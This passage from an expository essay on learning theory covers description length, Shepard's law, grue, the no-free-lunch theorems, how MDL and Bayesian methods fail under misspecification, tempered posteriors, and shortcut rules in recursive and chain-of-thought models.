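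Description length measures storage, whereas the Tolerance Principle is based on processing time, and a rule can have many more exceptions and still shorten the description. Suppose that 100 words take various endings and that stating an ending takes 5 bits. Listing every word's ending takes 500 bits. With a rule, the learner has to state the regular ending, the number of exceptions, which words they are and what endings they take. This takes fewer than 500 bits if there are at most 87 exceptions. If there are only two possible endings, so that each takes 1 bit, the limit is 38. A rule with 30 exceptions would therefore shorten the description in both cases, but under the Tolerance Principle children should not extend it to new words.

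Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle in 2016 by teaching children nine made-up nouns. For nine nouns, the principle allows four exceptions. When five nouns took the regular plural and four were exceptions, the children used the regular plural for every new noun. When only three were regular, they did not extend the rule to new nouns.

The sharp change between four and six exceptions fits the Tolerance Principle well, but learners could instead be minimising description length. If each ending takes 3 bits, listing all nine takes 27 bits. A rule with four exceptions takes about 25 bits and one with six takes about 31, so a learner that minimised description length would also use the rule in the first case and the list in the second. An experiment with many more words, about 30% of them exceptions, would distinguish the two theories better.

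The theories also differ in how they treat new words. A code can use a rule to store known words in fewer bits and still give a new word only a moderate probability of following the rule. The Tolerance Principle predicts that children will either extend the rule freely or not extend it at all.

### Shepard's law

People also generalise from one sound, colour or shape to another without learning an explicit rule. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for such cases. Under this law, the probability of responding to one thing as if it were another falls exponentially with the distance between them in a "psychological space", where things that seem alike are close together. If the probability halves over a certain distance, it halves again over the next equal distance.

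Researchers usually work out the distances from how often people confuse items, then check whether the confusions follow an exponential curve. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, cite supporting data on speech sounds, the sizes of circles, colours seen by people and pigeons, and the places where honeybees search for food. In other experiments, the probability follows a bell-shaped curve. Shepard suggested that this happens when people have trouble telling the items apart by eye or ear, which is different from deciding whether to treat them alike.

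Shepard explained the law as a result of uncertainty about how far a category extends. Suppose an animal finds one edible berry and knows that all berries within some range of colours are edible, but not how wide the range is. If the range has width s and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry's colour, a berry whose colour differs by d falls inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. The animal has to average this probability over the possible widths. If the weight of each width is proportional to s × e^(−s/c), where c is a constant, the average is exactly e^(−d/c). Other reasonable weights give similar curves.

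This is Bayesian averaging over hypotheses, where the hypotheses are ranges instead of grammars. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) reviews the long argument among psychologists over whether people generalise by rules or by similarity, and concludes that hybrid models, often Bayesian, have largely settled it. Each hypothesis in such a model is a definite rule, but the average over many of them falls off gradually with distance from the examples, as similarity does.

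One difficulty is that distance is the same in both directions, but people's judgements of similarity may not be. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, discusses Amos Tversky's finding that people rate Tel Aviv as more similar to New York than New York is to Tel Aviv. Tversky's explanation was that people associate more distinctive features with New York than with Tel Aviv, and pay more attention to the first item in a comparison.

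Shepard's distance is also hard to apply to sentences, stories and legal cases, which don't fit easily into a space with a few dimensions. Chater and Vitányi therefore replaced it with information distance, the length of the shortest program that turns each item into the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart if we compare them point by point, but their information distance is small because a short program can swap black and white.

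An exponential law follows from the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths. If a person responds to item a as if it were item b with probability p, an ideal code can specify b, given a, in log2(1/p) bits. For most complex items, no program can specify b in far fewer bits. The distance d is therefore close to log2(1/p), so p is close to 2^(−d). Chater and Vitányi proved a version of the law that holds with a probability approaching 1 for randomly chosen items.

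Their theorem requires only that a computer could calculate the probabilities of people's responses. It would therefore also hold for creatures that generalised very differently from people, so experiments that confirm Shepard's law give little evidence that minds compress information.

### Behaving as if compressing

Chater and Vitányi present information distance as an idealisation, like the assumption in economics that people make perfectly rational decisions. They don't suggest that people calculate it, which no computer program can do in general.

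A study that Jacob Feldman published in 2000 gives stronger evidence for compression. Participants learned categories defined by combinations of yes-or-no features, and the difficulty of a category was roughly proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it. Finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, but it is easy for categories as small as those in the experiment. So participants may have searched for short formulas, or they may have used another method that makes simple categories easier to learn.

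The evidence about grammar leaves the same uncertainty. Hsu and Chater say that their method isn't a model of what happens in a child's mind. It gives the learner two grammars to compare, whereas a child would first have to think of the right restriction. A program described in *Acquisition and Evolution of Natural Language* does literally compress, by creating competing grammars, measuring their description lengths and picking the grammar with the shortest. It learned rules with exceptions from positive examples alone, but only in a rudimentary language.

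Hsu and Chater suggest one way to look for a similar process in children. As a child hears more sentences, the length of the grammar becomes a smaller part of the total description, so older children should accept complicated rules more readily than younger ones. But a Bayesian learner with a corresponding prior would show the same change without storing anything in compressed form.

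## Does the choice of description language decide the answer?

Any hypothesis has a short description in some language. Choosing the language before seeing the data stops a learner from picking one to get a desired result, but it doesn't settle which language to choose. Critics conclude that the compression account assumes the preference it was supposed to explain. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* concedes that the simplest form of MDL is in danger of becoming arbitrary for this reason.

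### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's puzzle from the 1950s shows that a small change in the description language can change the answer. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before 2030. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

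Suppose a code for such rules uses one bit to record whether the colour word changes, one bit for the starting word and, if the word changes, 10 bits for the date, which is one of 1,024 possible dates.

| Rule | Bits in a language with "green" and "blue" | Bits in a language with "grue" and "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 2 | 12 |
| All emeralds are grue | 12 | 2 |

In the second language, "green" is the more complicated term, because it has to be defined as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". Both rules fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, so describing those emeralds takes the same number of bits under either rule. The odds therefore depend only on the 10-bit difference between the rules, and are 1,024 to 1 for green in the first language and for grue in the second. Examining another million emeralds before 2030 would not change those odds.

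We can't dismiss "grue" as unnatural just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman proposed trusting words that people have often used in successful predictions. This criterion depends on the history of a language, not on the length of descriptions in it.

Scientists also change languages, which changes their judgements of simplicity. John Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the example of general relativity. In 1919 the *New York Times* passed on a story that only twelve people in the world could understand Einstein's work. By 1973 the standard textbook was calling the theory's geometric foundation the simplest of any physical theory, and Newton's complicated by comparison. The theory was the same, but physicists had learned to write it in a geometric language that doesn't depend on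 coordinates.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual mathematical reply concerns universal languages, in which one can write any program. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that the choice among them changes Kolmogorov complexity by a limited amount. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

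|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program with the same output, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on x.

If one description is shorter than another by more than 2c bits in one language, it is also shorter in the other. Suppose c is 10,000 bits and the lengths in the name-verb example come from a universal language. After 20 sentences, the rule's description is 24 bits shorter than that of "anything goes" and 82 bits shorter than the list of 17 heard sentences. Both leads are far below 20,000 bits, so another universal language could reverse either of them. The lead over "anything goes" grows by 2 bits per sentence, so after about 10,000 sentences it passes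 20,000 bits and the change of language can no longer reverse it. The entire description of the 20 sentences takes only 136 bits, far less than c.

Nothing limits how large c can be. We can change an ordinary programming language so that the program "0" prints the list of 17 sentences, while any program beginning with "1" runs the rest of its text as usual. The new language is still universal, but the list takes one bit and every other hypothesis is one bit longer. Encoding the 20 sentences then takes 83 bits with the list and 137 with the rule.

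The theorem does help in the long run. Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true source, so changing languages raises the limit by at most about 0.35c. If c is 10,000, that is about 3,500 units of squared error, spread over an infinite sequence of predictions. But for green and grue, even a tiny constant is enough to change the answer, because no evidence gathered before 2030 can distinguish the two.

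*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) cites a related result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff's predictions. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by a well-known formal measure only if the measure and the agent use the same universal language.

Practical MDL avoids universal languages. The tutorial recommends a less expressive code suited to the problem, such as one for polynomials, even though such a code will miss some regularities. Within a chosen model, normalised maximum likelihood removes much of the remaining arbitrariness. It gives a coin with unknown bias the same complexity whether the bias is described as a probability or as odds. But someone still has to decide which models to consider and, if there are infinitely many, how many bits to use to name each one.

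### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general argument for one choice over another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and disliked them all. There are four possibilities for the other two:

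| Truth about the two untried kinds | Errors if the learner predicts "bad, bad" | Errors if it predicts "tasty, tasty" | Errors if it predicts "bad, tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all targets are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen cases, because each prediction is right for exactly half of the possible targets. A learner that predicts that a pattern will continue therefore does no better on average than one that predicts it will reverse.

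Treating all targets as equally likely is a choice of code. There are 256 ways to label the eight kinds of bowl, and a uniform distribution gives each an 8-bit description, so no hypothesis is shorter than another. It also gives each untried bowl a 50% chance of either label, whatever the learner has already tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore side with earlier critics who said that the uniform average describes a universe in which learning is impossible. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz pointed out that someone with this prior over infinite sequences of outcomes is certain in advance that no computer program could generate the sequence.

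The theorems are compatible with the Occam bound, which holds for every possible target. If every labelling were equally likely, the bound would still hold, but the learner would almost never find a short rule that fitted the data. In the earlier example, a 16-bit rule fitted all 200 labelled strings, about 134 of them distinct. With equally likely labellings, the chance that some 16-bit rule would fit them is at most 2^16/2^134, or less than one in 10^35.

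Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses a uniform distribution over problems as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and denies that the theorems recommend it. A learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets, and if it beats random guessing on some problems, it must lose by as much in total on the rest. Wolpert answers the objection that the real world isn't uniform by pointing out that as many non-uniform distributions favour one learner as favour its rival. He gives the same reply to researchers who tried to refute the theorems using Kolmogorov complexity. They assumed a prior that favours short programs and showed that some learners do better than others under that prior.

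Wolpert compares cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on data held back from training, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two do equally well on unseen cases. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but says that nobody has managed to formalise the assumption that justifies cross-validation.

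### Methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that anyone who claims all learners are equivalent has to justify assuming a uniform distribution over problems, or even assuming that any distribution governs which problems arise.

No single rule for turning data into predictions works in every situation where some rule works. An argument by Hilary Putnam shows why. Given any computable method for predicting the next bit of a sequence, one can construct a computable sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the method predicts. The method is always wrong on this sequence, but another computable method predicts it perfectly. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves a series of such results without averaging over anything. For example, any method, computable or not, fails for uncountably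 many infinite sequences, and there are only countably many for which it predicts every bit correctly from some point on.

But many standard methods are not rules of this kind, because they need a model as well as data. A Bayesian method needs a prior, and empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that one can justify such a method relative to whatever model the user supplies. Given enough independent examples and a class of limited capacity, the hypothesis with the fewest training errors will be close to the best in the class, while the one with the most training errors will be equally close to the worst. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. Suppose we train 1,000 methods on half of 10,000 examples and pick the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Its expected error is within 2.6 percentage points of the best method's, whereas anti-cross-validation,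 which picks the one with the most errors, comes close to the worst. So given a set of candidates and independent examples, there is a good reason to prefer cross-validation to anti-cross-validation.

The same reasoning applies to MDL, where the code is part of the input, so it justifies the method but not the code. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge this, and say that anyone who asks for a justification of the model faces Hume's problem again. They find some reassurance in the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to Hume. Hume thought that all inductive reasoning depended on one assumption, the uniformity of nature. Sober argued that every inference needs some assumption, but that different inferences can need different ones. A learner can often check an assumption about papayas or verbs, although the check will rely on further assumptions.

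Thornton tried to avoid the assumption. On his account, a learner only looks for an efficient way to represent the data it has already seen, and its predictions are a side effect. In his example, replacing five descriptions of white swans with one pattern raises the information carried per symbol from 2 bits to about 3, and the pattern also covers a medium-sized flying swan that nobody has observed. But Thornton adds that such predictions succeed only if the world is uniform, so his account doesn't explain why an efficient learner's generalisations should be right.

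### Background facts or a good strategy

Norton argues that simplicity never justifies a conclusion by itself, and that a successful appeal to simplicity stands in for background facts that would take longer to state. Suppose you find a single track of bird footprints on a beach, alternating left and right. You conclude that one bird made it, not two one-legged birds hopping in step, and this is the simpler hypothesis. Farther along, dozens of tracks cross the sand. The hypothesis with the fewest birds is now that one bird made them all, but most people would conclude that a flock did. They know that one-legged birds are rare and that flocks are common, and this knowledge supports both conclusions.

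Norton makes the same argument about fitting curves. The distance a stone falls is a parabola when plotted against time but a straight line when plotted against time squared, so a preference for straight lines leads to different results depending on the variable. The preference works when the variables suit the process that produced the data. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, an earlier chapter of his book, Norton argues that there is no answer to how the series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues without background facts. The next number is 9 if the series lists the odd numbers, but 11 if it lists 1 followed by the odd primes.

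Norton accepts that scientists should often test the simplest hypothesis first, even if simple hypotheses are no more likely to be true than complex ones. New data could have quickly refuted Edwin Hubble's 1929 proposal that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, whereas astronomers could have adjusted a tenth-degree polynomial to fit much of the new data. But Norton regards this as advice about the order of work, not a reason to think the simple hypothesis is true.

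Grünwald agrees in his tutorial that preferring simplicity is a strategy, not a claim about the world, and a strategy can be good even when the truth is complicated. Suppose the true curve is a slightly bent parabola, the best straight line differs from it by an average squared distance of 0.05, and the measurement noise has variance 1. Each coefficient estimated from n measurements adds about 1/n to the average squared distance between the learner's curve and the true one.

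| Measurements | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

With 10 measurements, a learner who knows that the straight line is false should still use it to predict. Sterkenburg similarly defends a preference for simplicity as a means to reliable learning, without assuming that the truth is simple.

This answers the complaint that the world may be complex, but it assumes that the learner aims to predict well from limited data and that some hypothesis with a short description is close enough to the truth to be useful. If the true curve zigzagged fifty times, the straight line would predict badly with any number of measurements. Whether a short hypothesis comes close depends on the code as well as the world, and this is where Norton says the background facts matter.

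Norton's conclusion assumes that a preference for simplicity is justified only if the preferred hypothesis is more likely to be true. Someone who only wants good predictions can reject that assumption. But Norton's point about language still holds, because the strategic argument supports having some short list of hypotheses to try first but gives no reason to put "green" on it instead of "grue".

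### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes to stop measuring length and choose the hypothesis that rules out the least. His definitions start from a finite vocabulary of basic facts:

- A statement is a set of facts that can all hold together, and its description length is the number of facts in it.
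- The extension of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, or in other words, all the ways of adding detail to it.
- The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension.

A task consists of some situations and the correct decisions in them. A hypothesis is a statement, and it fits the task if it allows exactly those decisions in those situations. One statement is weaker than another if it is compatible with more complete descriptions of the world. Adding a fact to a statement makes it longer and never makes it weaker, so short hypotheses are often weak too. But Bennett gives an example with two hypotheses that both fit the task. The first contains one fact and is compatible with two of six complete descriptions, while the second contains two facts and is compatible with four. MDL as Bennett defines it picks the first because it is shorter, and his criterion picks the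 second because it is weaker.

Bennett's theorem is that if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples maximises the chance of generalising to a larger task that includes them. In the proof, N decisions lie outside the known situations. If a hypothesis allows W of them, then 2^W of the 2^N possible sets of correct decisions contain only decisions it allows. Its chance of generalising is therefore 2^W/2^N, which doubles with each additional decision it allows.

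This result is surprising because a uniform distribution over targets makes all learners equal in the no-free-lunch theorems. The difference comes from how the proof counts successes. Under Bennett's definition, a hypothesis succeeds only if it allows exactly the correct decisions. For any given set of situations, each hypothesis succeeds for only one set of correct decisions, so if all combinations of situations and correct decisions are equally likely, every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same chance of success. In the proof, however, a hypothesis counts as successful whenever its extension contains all the correct decisions, even if it also allows wrong ones.

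In the first John-and-Mary example, 8,192 sets of strings fitted the three heard sentences. The same two ways of counting give very different scores there:

| Hypothesis | Sets that lie inside it | Sets that it matches exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 8,192 | 1 |
| A name, then a verb | 2 | 1 |
| The list of what was heard | 1 | 1 |

So the uniform assumption alone doesn't establish the result. Weaker hypotheses do better if rejecting something correct counts as a failure and accepting something wrong does not. Bennett's learner has some protection against over-generalising, since its hypothesis must exclude the wrong decisions in situations it has already seen. A child who hears only correct sentences has no such protection, and the weakest hypothesis would always be that every sentence is correct.

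Bennett (2024) defends the uniform distribution by arguing that the environment makes no value judgements and so favours no task over another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up treating uniform distributions as neutral.

The experiments are better evidence for weakness than the theorem is, because only exact matches counted as successes. Bennett's program learned 4-bit addition and multiplication from some of the 16 possible examples, and succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 correct answers and nothing else.

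| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. (The 2024 paper reports this as a 110–500% improvement, but 1.1 times as often is a 10% improvement.) However, the result comes from two hand-picked tasks in one vocabulary, and Bennett compared weakness only with the length of the hypothesis. Full MDL also counts the bits needed to encode the data, and when examples are random draws from the target, a narrow hypothesis that fits them needs fewer of those bits than a weak one.

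Bennett's later argument about language doesn't depend on the theorem. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, each hypothesis is equivalent to a single fact, so all hypotheses are equally short and length can't help choose between them. With a limited vocabulary, length can be a good guide if widely useful hypotheses have short descriptions. Bennett argues that this happens because people design languages for a purpose and natural selection favours organisms whose ways of representing the world are versatile. This is close to Norton's view, with the background facts built into the vocabulary. It would also explain why compression works so well in practice, but Bennett argues the evolutionary part only briefly and doesn't test it.

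### The same choice in the other two accounts

In Bayesian inference, the choice of language becomes a choice of prior, and the 10 bits that separated green from grue become prior odds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if the prior expresses what the learner really believes, the Bayesian method is the best one by the learner's own standards, but this is equally true for a learner who believes in grue.

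In statistical learning theory, the choice of description language becomes a choice of hypothesis class. Capacity doesn't depend on vocabulary, so renaming the colours can't change a guarantee. But a class that contains only "all emeralds are green" has the same capacity as one that contains only "all emeralds are grue", and both rules have zero training error. They therefore get the same guarantee, which is correct for both because it covers only new emeralds from the same source as the sample. The sample contains only emeralds examined before 2030, and the two rules agree about those.

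## When no rule is right, or conditions change

More data usually correct a learner's early mistakes, but a learner that minimises description length can overfit forever if no hypothesis in its class describes the source correctly, a situation called misspecification. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007), after publishing a first version of the result in 2004.

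### A new lucky rule for every sample

Suppose every papaya has an infinite numbered list of yes-or-no features, and each rule calls a papaya tasty exactly when it has one particular feature. Rule 0 misclassifies 20% of papayas, and every other rule misclassifies 30%. The code uses 3 bits for rule 0 and slightly more than log2 k bits for rule k, which is close to the minimum for a prefix code over an infinite list.

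In Grünwald and Langford's construction, 40% of the papayas are easy, and on these every feature except feature 0 matches the taste. On the other 60%, each of those features is a separate coin toss, so each rule gets half of these papayas wrong. Feature 0 is wrong at random 20% of the time. After 1,000 papayas, the learner compares the following descriptions:

1. Rule 0 has made about 200 mistakes. Stating which papayas it got wrong takes about 717 bits, so its total is about 720.
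2. Any other rule is right about all the easy papayas, and has one chance in 2^600 of also being right about all 600 hard ones.
3. Because the list is endless, some rule does get them all right. The first one to do so typically has a number around 2^600, so naming it takes about 619 bits. It has no mistakes to state.
4. The lucky rule gives the shorter description, so the learner picks it and is wrong about 30% of new papayas.

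That rule soon makes mistakes on new papayas, but by then another rule further down the list fits all the data. After 10,000 papayas, the totals are about 7,216 bits for rule 0 and 6,025 for the new lucky rule. In general, if the best rule has error rate μ, stating its mistakes takes about H(μ) bits per example, where H(μ) = μ log2(1/μ) + (1 − μ) log2(1/(1 − μ)). Naming a lucky rule with a true error rate of μ′ takes about 2μ′ bits per example. The learner can therefore end up with any error rate below H(μ)/2, which is 36% when the best rule's error rate is 20%.

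The two-part code wrongly treats a rule's mistakes here as noise unrelated to anything else about the papaya. On the easy papayas, all the other features agree and reveal the taste, but no rule in the class can use this because each uses only one feature. Barron and Cover's theorem doesn't help either, because their index stays well above zero when every hypothesis is far from the truth.

A learner that minimises the Occam bound, which adds a square-root penalty to the training error, does converge to the best rule. After 1,000 papayas, the version of the bound that Grünwald and Langford use is about 27% for rule 0 and 47% for the lucky rule. So MDL fails here because of how it trades rule length against mistakes, and the same code works well with a different trade-off.

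Averaging over rules, as a full Bayesian learner does, reduces the damage because the separate mistakes of many rules tend to cancel out. Grünwald and Langford defeated this with a source on which the bad rules also make mistakes together. Suppose all rules, including rule 0, can only guess on 40% of papayas, and all except rule 0 are wrong on another 5%. Naming a rule that guessed correctly every time takes 0.40 bits per papaya and stating its other mistakes takes 0.29, for a total of 0.69, while rule 0 needs 0.72. The posterior weight therefore moves to the bad rules, and their combined prediction is wrong 25% of the time. With this method the error can reach almost 25.9%. Grünwald and Langford suspect that averaging can do as badly as selecting, but have no proof.

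### How much the penalty matters

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, studied a learner that minimises

λ × (bits for the rule) + (bits for its mistakes).

Ordinary MDL has λ = 1. They calculated the worst error rate that the learner can approach as data accumulate, over all codes and sources for which the best rule has error rate L*. For λ up to 1, it is

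1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

For λ above 1, their formula simplifies to an equation for the worst error rate q, which lies between L* and one half:

−(λ − 1) log2(q^a + (1 − q)^a) = H(L*), where a = λ/(λ − 1).

The case λ = 1 is the easiest to derive. Let each bad rule be wrong on every example independently with probability q. Such a rule fits all m examples by luck with probability (1 − q)^m, so naming the first rule that does so takes about m log2(1/(1 − q)) bits. This is less than the m × H(L*) bits needed to encode the best rule's mistakes exactly when q is below 1 − 2^(−H(L*)). Zhu and Srebro also proved that no source can lead the learner to a higher limit.

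| Penalty weight λ | Worst limiting error when the best rule's error is 20% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 100 | 20.1% |

With λ = 1, the limit is better than a coin toss whenever the best rule is. But when the best rule's error is small, the limit can be many times larger. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, the learner can end up wrong 5.4% of the time. Larger values of λ reduce the excess error, but no fixed value removes it.

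The excess error disappears only if λ grows with the sample size m, but more slowly than m/log m. If λ grows in proportion to √m, the excess error shrinks roughly as 1/√m, much as it does with structural risk minimisation. If λ is more than ten times m, the penalty can outweigh any evidence, and the learner may underfit however large the sample gets, with an error close to 50%. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) found the same curve of worst-case errors for PAC-Bayes learners, which spread their weight over many rules.

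Ordinary MDL eventually reaches the best error rate if the best rule's mistakes are pure noise. Even then, no single sample size is enough for every code and source.

### Tempered and safe Bayes

Bayesians can make the same repair by raising the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior weight of h ∝ prior of h × P(data | h)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, with η = 0 the learner ignores the data, and a value in between gives a tempered posterior. In terms of code lengths, each bit saved on the data counts as only η bits, so η corresponds to 1/λ.

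In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested this on a more ordinary problem, fitting polynomials. The true curve was the flat line y = 0. About half the points were scattered around it with random noise, and the rest were exactly at (0, 0). The model assumed equal noise everywhere. The points at the origin made standard Bayes overfit, even though they lie on the true curve. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. Standard Bayes did very well when trained only on the noisy points.

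They trace the problem to what they call hypercompression, in which a mixture of hypotheses compresses the data better than the best single hypothesis in the model. An average of many wavy curves that all pass close to the origin can be less uncertain there than elsewhere. No single curve in the model can do this, because each has the same noise level everywhere. The mixture is therefore good at assigning probabilities to the data, but its average curve predicts badly.

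Grünwald and Langford give a small example of the same conflict. For each case, one of three rules, chosen at random, gives the correct label, and the other two both copy a single coin toss. Each rule is therefore wrong a third of the time. An equal mixture of the three encodes the labels in about 0.79 bits each, compared with 0.92 for the best single rule. But the mixture predicts the majority label, which is always the coin toss, so it is wrong half the time. Enlarging the model to include such mixtures would therefore improve compression but make classification worse.

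The right η depends on the unknown source. Grünwald's "SafeBayes" method chooses η by testing how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next observation. It scores the hypotheses separately and averages their scores, so compression that only the mixture achieves doesn't count. In the polynomial example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, SafeBayes predicted much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. Cross-validation and the standard criteria AIC and BIC also had serious problems with these data.

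The guarantee for tempering depends on a "central condition", which *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) describes. Let h* be the best available hypothesis. The condition requires that, for every hypothesis h, the average of

(P(x | h) / P(x | h*))^η

is at most 1. If h* is true, this holds with η = 1, because probabilities add up to at most 1. If no hypothesis is true, it may hold only for a smaller η, or not at all. When it does hold, and the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near h*, a tempered posterior with a suitably small η quickly concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly as good as h*.

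The drawback is slower learning. Halving η has the same effect as doubling Barron and Cover's penalty factor, so the child in the name-verb example would need twice as many sentences to give up "anything goes". Tempering also spreads out the posterior, which can correct overconfidence, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that one learning rate generally can't give the right amount of uncertainty for every parameter.

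Choosing η from the data also has problems. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) ran simulations in which SafeBayes gave a roughly constant value, but Bayesian cross-validation gave values that shrank roughly as 1/n when the model was wrong. They proved that once η falls below about 1/√n, the posterior mean can differ from the best-fitting parameters by more than the usual sampling error. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proved that another proposed method, which checks whether the posterior could have produced the observed data, can't distinguish between learning rates at all in a standard linear model.

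### How common the bad case is

Misspecification is normal, since people rarely know exactly how their data arose, but lasting failure of this kind is harder to produce. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that the learning problem they constructed is unlikely to arise in practice. The failure requires a class of rules with infinite VC dimension, because in a class with finite VC dimension the learner eventually runs out of new rules that fit the data by luck. Decision trees can also avoid this failure if the learner estimates a separate error rate for each branch, since a large enough tree can then describe almost any pattern of noise.

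A learner that eventually recovers can still overfit for a long time. When Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with a large but finite number of coefficients, standard Bayes recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have if the model had been correct. They say further study is needed to determine whether real data cause such problems.

In many ordinary problems, tempering makes little difference in the long run. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that ordinary and tempered posteriors converge on the same hypotheses whenever both converge, even if the model is wrong. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) likewise finds that tuning the learning rate has little theoretical benefit for prediction. The case for tempering is therefore strongest when the model is very flexible, the data are limited and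 the noise is uneven.

### New cases from a different source

So far, new cases have come from the same source as the sample. When the source changes, equally short rules that agree on the sample can make different predictions, as the rules about green and grue emeralds do. If all soft papayas on one island are orange and all hard ones are green, tasting them can't show whether softness or colour predicts taste on a second island, where some papayas are soft and green.

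A guarantee still holds in a weaker form if the new source is similar enough to the old one. For example, if no kind of papaya is more than three times as common on the second island as on the first, a rule's error can at most triple.

When the rules that fit the data differ in length, compression selects the shortest, which may be the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* calls a rule a shortcut if it fits all the training examples and is shorter than the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule accepts only strings of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the learner sees every string of up to four digits with its correct label. The only accepted strings are 01 and 0011, and a list of those two can be shorter than a rule that counts digits. The list under-generalises because it rejects 000111.

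A shortcut can also over-generalise. In another of the paper's examples, each positive case is a ring with two marked points exactly opposite each other, and each negative case has the two points on separate rings. The rule "the points are connected" fits all these cases, but it also accepts points that are next to each other.

The paper applies this idea to language models that solve problems in steps. A chain-of-thought model uses everything written so far, while a recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, works from that context alone and returns the answer. If new problems come from the same source as the training problems, the difference matters little, because a chain-of-thought model can simulate the recursive one with a description only a constant factor longer. Its guarantee is therefore weaker by at most about that factor.

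For problems from a different source, the paper proves a theorem under these assumptions:

- The correct next step depends only on the relevant part of the text, such as the current subproblem.
- The labels contain no errors, and the learned rule fits all the training examples.
- The same code measures the length of rules that read the whole text and rules that read only the relevant part.

Suppose the learned rule uses the whole text and is shorter than every rule that fits the examples using only the relevant part. Then for at least one training example, the learned rule gives the right answer from the full text but a wrong answer from the relevant part alone.

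The proof is by contradiction. If the learned rule gave the same answers on the relevant parts alone, applying it to just those parts would still fit every example. It would then be a rule that reads only the relevant part, so it could not be shorter than every such rule. So this gap in length can't arise if the training set also includes each relevant part on its own, although the learner could still choose a bad rule of equal length.

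The researchers trained small networks of both kinds on worked solutions to arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. The training solutions had up to 595 tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the test solutions were longer.

| Length of solution, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% correct | 99.6% correct |
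| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The recursive model did worse on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. The theory gives no guarantee for unfamiliar subproblems.

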